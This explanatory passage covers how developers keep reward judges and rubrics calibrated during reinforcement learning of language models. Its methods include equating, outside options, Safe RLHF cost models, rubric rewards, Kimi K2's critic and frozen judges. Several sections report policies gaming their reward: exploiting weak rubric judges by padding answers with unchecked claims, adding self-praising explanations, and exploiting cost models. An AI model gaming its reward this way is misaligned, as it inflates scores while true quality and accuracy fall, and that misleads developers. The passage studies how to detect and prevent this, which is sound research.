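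The second group did a quarter of a standard deviation better on the common questions. On the other questions, the same improvement would be worth 2.5 marks, but the average rose by 4, so the new questions were probably about 1.5 marks easier. England's National Reference Test links years in a similar way, but it is a separate test.

If students have seen the common questions before, equating overestimates both the students' ability and the difficulty of the new questions. Test makers can catch some leaks by checking each common question separately, since one that suddenly becomes much easier relative to the others may have leaked. The same applies to test questions that end up in a model's training data.

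Saved answers can link two judges in the same way. This helps when a developer still has the old judge's scores but can no longer run the judge, perhaps because a company has withdrawn the model. In the opening example, the new judge scores the old answers 0.9 points higher than the old judge did. Subtracting 0.9 from the new judge's score of 7.6 for the new answers gives 6.7, although the old judge would have given them 6.5. Equating therefore credits the policy with the extra 0.2 that the new judge gives only to new answers.

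In comparative judgement, examiners repeatedly choose the better of two scripts, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores. These scores have no fixed zero, but examiners can set one by including scripts from earlier years and keeping those scripts' scores fixed. Suppose a script that only just passed has a score of 0 and one that only just got the top grade has a score of 2. If a new script beats the first 73% of the time and the second 27%, its score is 1.

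Two reference scripts also provide a check on the examiners, who should prefer the better one about 88% of the time. If that figure falls to 60%, they no longer see the same difference in quality, and scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. A developer could do the same with a few saved answers that experts have placed at known levels, including one that is barely acceptable.

### Checks during a training run

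No single measurement covers all the ways in which training can go wrong, so developers need several:

| Check | Can reveal | Can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on labelled questions outside the training data | Answers getting worse while the reward rises | Failures on kinds of question that the set doesn't include |
| The current judge's scores for saved answers | Leniency and changes in ranking | Errors that the judge makes only on new kinds of answer |
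| Matches against a fixed archive of models | Cycling and lost skills | Flaws that the judge of the matches overlooks |
| Spread of scores within each group | Crowding near the maximum and groups with no training signal | Whether equal scores mean equally good or equally bad answers |
| Variety of answers | Collapse onto a few answers | Varied answers that are all wrong |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Small changes that add up over many rounds | Whether the changes are improvements |

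A small labelled set is enough to detect a large drop in performance but not a slight one. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. Using the set to choose between versions of the model also makes the winner look better than it is. If 20 versions are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. Developers therefore need a second set that they use only after choosing. Even if none of 300 answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be up to about 1%, at 95% confidence.

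Variety needs to be measured across prompts as well as within each group. If all the answers to one maths problem agree, the model may know the solution, but if the answers to different problems also agree, it has probably collapsed, as in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments.

Averages can hide rare changes. If the policy's behaviour changes completely on one prompt in 1,000, with a divergence of 5 nats on that prompt, the average divergence rises by only 0.005 nats. A wide spread of scores can also be misleading, because a judge that scores at random can produce the same spread.

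All these checks become less reliable if developers turn them into rewards, because the policy can then learn to exploit them. Saved answers also become outdated, since they don't contain the policy's newer tricks. To find new tricks, people need to read some of the policy's current answers in every round, including those with the highest scores. If one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score, as in the earlier best-of-four example, a random sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including one. The ten highest-scoring answers out of 100,000 would almost certainly include several.

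## Ways to fix an absolute standard in training

Saved answers and outside tests can show that a standard has slipped, but to prevent that, a developer has to build something fixed into the training.

### Letting raters reject every answer

When raters must pick one of two answers, their choice doesn't show whether either is acceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, also let raters reject all the answers. They borrow this idea from economists' models of choice, where it is called the outside option.

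Let $\tilde R_i$ be the score of answer $i$ and $\tilde R_0$ the score of rejecting all the answers. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of each choice is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. Dividing the probability of choosing answer $i$ by the probability of rejecting everything gives

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(0)}=e^{\tilde R_i-\tilde R_0},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R_i=\tilde R_i-\tilde R_0=\log\frac{P(i)}{P(0)}.$$

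The unknown constant in Bradley–Terry scores cancels in this difference. The new score $R_i$ is the log-odds of accepting the answer rather than rejecting everything, and it is zero when raters are equally likely to do either. The two pairs below would look identical without the outside option, because in each pair, three quarters of the raters who choose an answer prefer the same one.

| | Choose the better answer | Choose the worse answer | Reject both | Score of the better answer | Score of the worse answer |
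|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pair | 30% | 10% | 60% | −0.69 | −1.79 |
| Strong pair | 60% | 20% | 20% | +1.10 | 0 |

A score of zero is a low bar for some uses. A developer who wants raters to accept medical advice 99 times for every time they reject it needs a score of about 4.6. The bar also depends on the prompt, since Rho and Lee expect people to forgive small errors more readily in a story than in a factual answer. If raters come to expect more as models improve, a response will have to be better to score zero.

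Careless handling of the data can also shift the zero point of the scores. Throwing away half of the rejections, perhaps to balance the data set, adds 0.69 to every score, so an answer that 40% of raters accept would look acceptable. Raters for the HelpSteer2-Preference data set could mark both answers as invalid, but its makers left those examples out of training.

Near-copies cause a different error. If 60% of raters would accept an answer shown alone, it scores +0.41. If it appears next to a near-copy, those raters may split evenly between the two, giving each 30% and a score of −0.29. A policy that has narrowed often produces near-copies, so its good answers could start to score as unacceptable. Rho and Lee acknowledge that their formula assumes unrelated alternatives. Showing raters one answer at a time would avoid the problem.

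A test of the method used a small model, Gemma 3 270M, to continue IMDB film reviews. A continuation counted as acceptable if its sentiment was positive, and a sentiment classifier with random noise replaced human raters. When the system chose the best of 32 samples instead of taking one, the average answer improved, but false acceptances (unacceptable answers that the reward model scores above zero) rose from 104 to 210. Each extra sample gives the reward model another chance to overrate an unacceptable answer.

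The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of samples. Let $F(r)$ be the share of answers to hard prompts that score at most $r$. For $N$ samples, Rho and Lee choose the threshold $\tau_N$ so that

$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0).$$

If 95% of single answers to hard prompts score below zero, the best of 16 will score above zero 56% of the time. The adjusted threshold brings that rate back to 5%. In the experiment, the system wrote 16 answers, stopped if the best one passed, and otherwise wrote 16 more. False acceptances fell 70%, from 210 to 63.

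Average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466, but that understates the cost. The share of accepted answers that really were acceptable rose from 88.0% to 94.3%. Together with the counts of false acceptances, this implies that correct acceptances fell from about 1,540 to about 1,040, so the system also turned down about a third of the good answers it used to accept. (Both totals are larger than the 1,000 test prompts that Rho and Lee describe, so at least one of their figures must be wrong.)

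This experiment filtered answers without training the policy. In GRPO, subtracting the group average would again remove the zero point from each advantage. A developer could still use the zero point as a constant baseline, much like CoRPO's threshold, or to keep unacceptable answers from becoming the preferred examples in DPO. The calibrated threshold would also need regular updates, because it depends on how the current policy's answers score.

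Labels for individual answers can also fix the scale. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, and labels of good, normal or bad tie parts of the scale to levels of quality. Only some training pairs need these labels. Adding them changed average ranking accuracy little, from 74.2% to 73.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 73.1% to 73.8% for a 72-billion-parameter one. This is unsurprising, since a ranking test doesn't measure whether ratings match the right levels of quality.

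Some judges give scores that look absolute but aren't tied to a fixed standard. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to score answers one at a time, but rewards it only for scoring the preferred answer above the rejected one. Scores of 9 and 8 earn the same reward as scores of 3 and 2. The judge ranks well, with 78.7% on one benchmark against 70.3% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data. But the reward doesn't determine what a 9 means, so that has to come from the judge's instructions and earlier training.

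### A separate limit on harm

A single score lets an answer make up for being harmful by being very helpful. In Safe RLHF, Josef Dai and colleagues (2023) therefore train two models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, called the cost model. Human raters compare answers for harm and also label each one as harmful or harmless. If $y_h$ is the more harmful answer of a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the cost model $C$ minimizes

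$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is an ordinary comparison, which can't fix a zero. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, so the sign of the cost separates them even when both answers in a pair are harmful.

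Training then raises average helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. It does this by maximizing helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times cost, and by raising $\lambda$ whenever the average cost is above the limit. For the request for a scam message in the earlier example, the scores might be as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Cost | Total with λ = 0.5 | Total with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
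| Convincing message | 9 | 5 | 6.5 | −1 |
| Outline with a warning | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | −5 | 2.5 | 10 |

This also works with group averages. Subtracting the average cost hides whether a whole group is harmful, but the raw average still determines $\lambda$, which keeps rising as long as the policy is too harmful overall. But the policy still can't learn from refusals until it produces some.

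Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on a 7-billion-parameter model, collecting new human labels in each round, and the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. These labels are expensive, and a policy can exploit a cost model as it can any other judge.

A limit on the average harm score also lets very safe answers to some prompts offset harmful answers to others. For example, nine answers that score −1 and one that scores +9 average zero. Rectified Policy Optimization (Xiyue Peng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by applying the limit to each prompt separately.

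### Scoring answers against written criteria

A rubric lists criteria for an answer, each with a weight, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers met. An answer's score doesn't depend on the other answers in its group, and the criteria it met or missed show the reasons for the score. If a doctor only marks which of two answers about a drug is better, that label doesn't show whether the preferred answer gave the right dose. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that criterion-by-criterion scores keep this information and can still be used to rank answers.

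The criteria can also set a minimum standard for training pairs. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. The preferred answer may get partial credit on at most one essential criterion and must get full credit on the rest. The rejected answer must fail an essential criterion or get only partial credit on at least two. If all the samples are bad, no pair qualifies, whereas ordinary self-rewarding would train on the least bad one.

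Training on these pairs raised the average score on three tests from 81.14 to 82.69. Choosing pairs only by whether the final answer was right lowered the average to 75.82. The methods differ in more than the minimum standard, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from that standard.

Judging is the main computational burden, since every answer needs a verdict on every criterion. Xie and colleagues reduced this burden by training a simple classifier on the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With the classifier as the judge for GRPO, a policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the score reached 0.594, and the judge took 10.7 times as long. But GPT-4o had labelled the classifier's training data, so the classifier inherits GPT-4o's standard along with any mistakes in it.

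### How policies exploit rubrics

Weak judges can be risky over a long training run. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the verdicts. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by the whole panel.

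| Training judge | Subject | Wrongly credited at first | Wrongly credited by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| Weak | Science | 63% | 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21% throughout | No upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28% throughout | No upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The judges mostly made three kinds of mistake, in similar proportions: they gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for something the answer only implied, or for a related but different claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

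Better judging solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The panel preferred the policy trained with the strong medical judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 2.91 points less concise and 0.85 points less accurate.

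About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion requiring an answer about pregnancy to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass. A policy can meet many such criteria by writing more, and it loses little if some of the extra claims are false. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is a correlation. They also ran each setting only once, and their panel consists of models that may miss the same errors as the judges.

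They offer a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They sample answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely the policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities closes as the policy learns to follow the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric. So the measure can show when the policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not whether the rubric is missing something.

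### Repairing or rewriting the rubric

Some developers try to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to particular criteria. Dropout can't make up for a criterion missing from the full rubric, such as a penalty for false claims.

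Adding criteria during training can catch faults that appear only after the policy has changed, but it also changes what a score means. An answer that meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria scores 80%. If the developer adds two criteria and the answer meets neither, its score falls to 67%. The developer can still compare results with earlier rounds by keeping the old criteria and reporting the score on them separately.

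Recent methods for agents that improve themselves differ in whether the grading criteria stay fixed. *GUARD* (2026) has a model write a checklist from the task description and the available tools before seeing any attempt at the task, then freezes the checklist. The agent's answers can't influence the checklist, but it may miss things nobody anticipated. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), the rubrics change along with the agent. As a safeguard, the judge must quote the step that breaks a criterion and is told not to guess whether the attempt succeeded.

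If developers also train the critic, it needs its own fixed standard. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics that suggest improvements to a model's answers. One version rewards the critic if the revised answer is better than the first draft, and another rewards it for the quality of the criticism. Both compare each criticism's reward with the rewards of others in the same group, so the critic's grade is relative too. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) gives the critic an external standard by telling it to base its advice strictly on the task's official score.

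### Proofs, tests and known answers

A program that checks a proof, runs tests on code or compares a result with a known answer applies the same standard however much the policy changes, and a fluent explanation doesn't affect its result. The main limitation is that most requests to a language model can't be checked this way.

Even where an external check exists, it covers only part of what matters. A formal proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches what the person asking meant. Tests can miss a bug, and a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. In the image experiment by Yu and colleagues, choosing training pairs by correctness alone made the model worse, which suggests that final answers can be too coarse a signal.

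Some proof training also relies on model judges. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a Nemotron model to write proofs for olympiad problems. A DeepSeek model judged the starting model's proofs, and the researchers kept the 9,597 problems that the starting model solved in one to three of four attempts. GPT-5.5 then graded the trained model's proofs on 133 other problems. Using a different company's model for this grading makes the results less likely to reflect the quirks of one judge. The researchers also dropped a part of the reward from DeepSeek's earlier work that depended on the model's analysis of its own proof.

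### Kimi K2's critic

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to extend the benefits of checkable tasks to open-ended ones when it trained Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025. The same model wrote answers and judged them:

1. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained the model to judge, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
2. For open-ended prompts, the model wrote several answers and compared them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics described general qualities such as clarity and objectivity, some banned particular tricks, and people wrote others for specific kinds of request.
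3. For tasks such as maths and coding, programs checked the answers. Moonshot used these results to keep updating the critic throughout training.

The rules banned tricks such as opening with praise for the user and explaining why the answer was good. *Writing-Zero* showed that policies learn to add such explanations when a judge rewards them. But Moonshot acknowledged that the rules also discouraged disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", so the critic could favour confident answers to questions that called for caution.

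The checkable tasks limit the critic's drift, because if it starts to prefer wrong solutions, its judgments will conflict with the results of the programs that check them. The critic still only compares essays with each other, though, so these tasks don't give it a minimum standard for essays. K2's benchmark results reflect all of its training, so they don't show how much the critic's updates contributed.

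Moonshot has since put more emphasis on using several judges. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), programs still check tasks with verifiable solutions, while reward models write out evaluations that grade qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal, both in chat and for coding and search agents. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics suited to different tasks to make exploitation harder. Its methods for Kimi K3 are harder to determine because, according to 许 (2026) in the Chinese news article *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, it released K3's weights in July 2026 but not its reward models or full training pipeline.

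### Does calibration carry over to open-ended tasks?

Training a critic on maths and code probably helps it notice contradictions, false steps and ignored instructions, which matter in essays and advice too. It seems less likely to improve the critic's sense of tone, or of when a warning is needed, because no program rewards the critic for getting these right.

Limited evidence suggests that model judges are more reliable on checkable requirements than on softer qualities. When Xie and colleagues had people check GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 answers, the weighted agreement was 90.9%, and the disagreements were mostly about qualities such as completeness and clarity rather than facts or explicit instructions. A critic calibrated on checkable tasks is therefore trained mostly on the kinds of judgments that model judges already make best.

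The updates could even do harm, because training a critic on code could change how it grades essays, much as training in writing changed the judge in *Meta-Rewarding*. Developers can test for this with pairs of essays that experts have ranked. If the critic's accuracy on code rises from 80% to 90% while its agreement with the experts stays at 65%, the calibration hasn't transferred to essays. If agreement falls, the updates are making the critic worse at judging essays.

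### Frozen and slowly updated judges

Freezing the judge is the simplest remedy for leniency and changes in ranking, and it requires no new labels. But a frozen judge becomes less reliable as the policy's answers grow less like those in the judge's training data, as happened in the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

A slowly updated judge, as in *M-GRPO* and one version of Co-rewarding, delays drift but doesn't reduce its eventual speed. If the policy changes at a constant rate and the judge closes 1% of the gap between them at each step, the judge ends up trailing the policy by about 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, it has drifted about as far as the policy had after 900.

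The delay can still help prevent a sudden collapse. But for a lasting standard, a developer would do better to freeze the judge for a whole round, train a new one on new human labels for the policy's latest answers, check it on saved answers, and then replace the old judge.

The table compares how the remedies affect the four kinds of drift. Most remedies that keep a judge stable do little to stop a policy's outputs from becoming less varied, so developers may also need a penalty for diverging from the original model or a bonus for variety.

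| Remedy | Scores rise for unchanged work | Ranking of answers changes | Policy narrows | True quality or safety falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection option | Shows a drop below the minimum only if raters' standards hold | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it | Can block bad answers that the judge recognizes |
| Frozen cost model with a limit | Prevents it for harm scores | Prevents it for harm scores | Doesn't prevent it | Limits the kinds of harm that the model recognizes |
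| Fixed rubric and frozen judge | Prevents it | Prevents it | May encourage answers that all follow the checklist | Limits listed faults but can encourage unlisted ones |
| Rubric revised during training | Makes total scores hard to compare | Changes it on purpose | May slow it | Can catch new faults |
| Proofs, tests and known answers | Prevents it | Prevents it | Doesn't prevent it | Protects only what the check covers |
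| Critic updated on checkable tasks | Limits it on those tasks | Limits it on those tasks | Doesn't prevent it | Uncertain for open-ended tasks |
| Frozen judge without a rubric | Prevents it | Prevents it | Doesn't prevent it | Protects less as answers change |
| Slowly updated judge | Delays it | Delays it | Can delay collapse | Can delay it |
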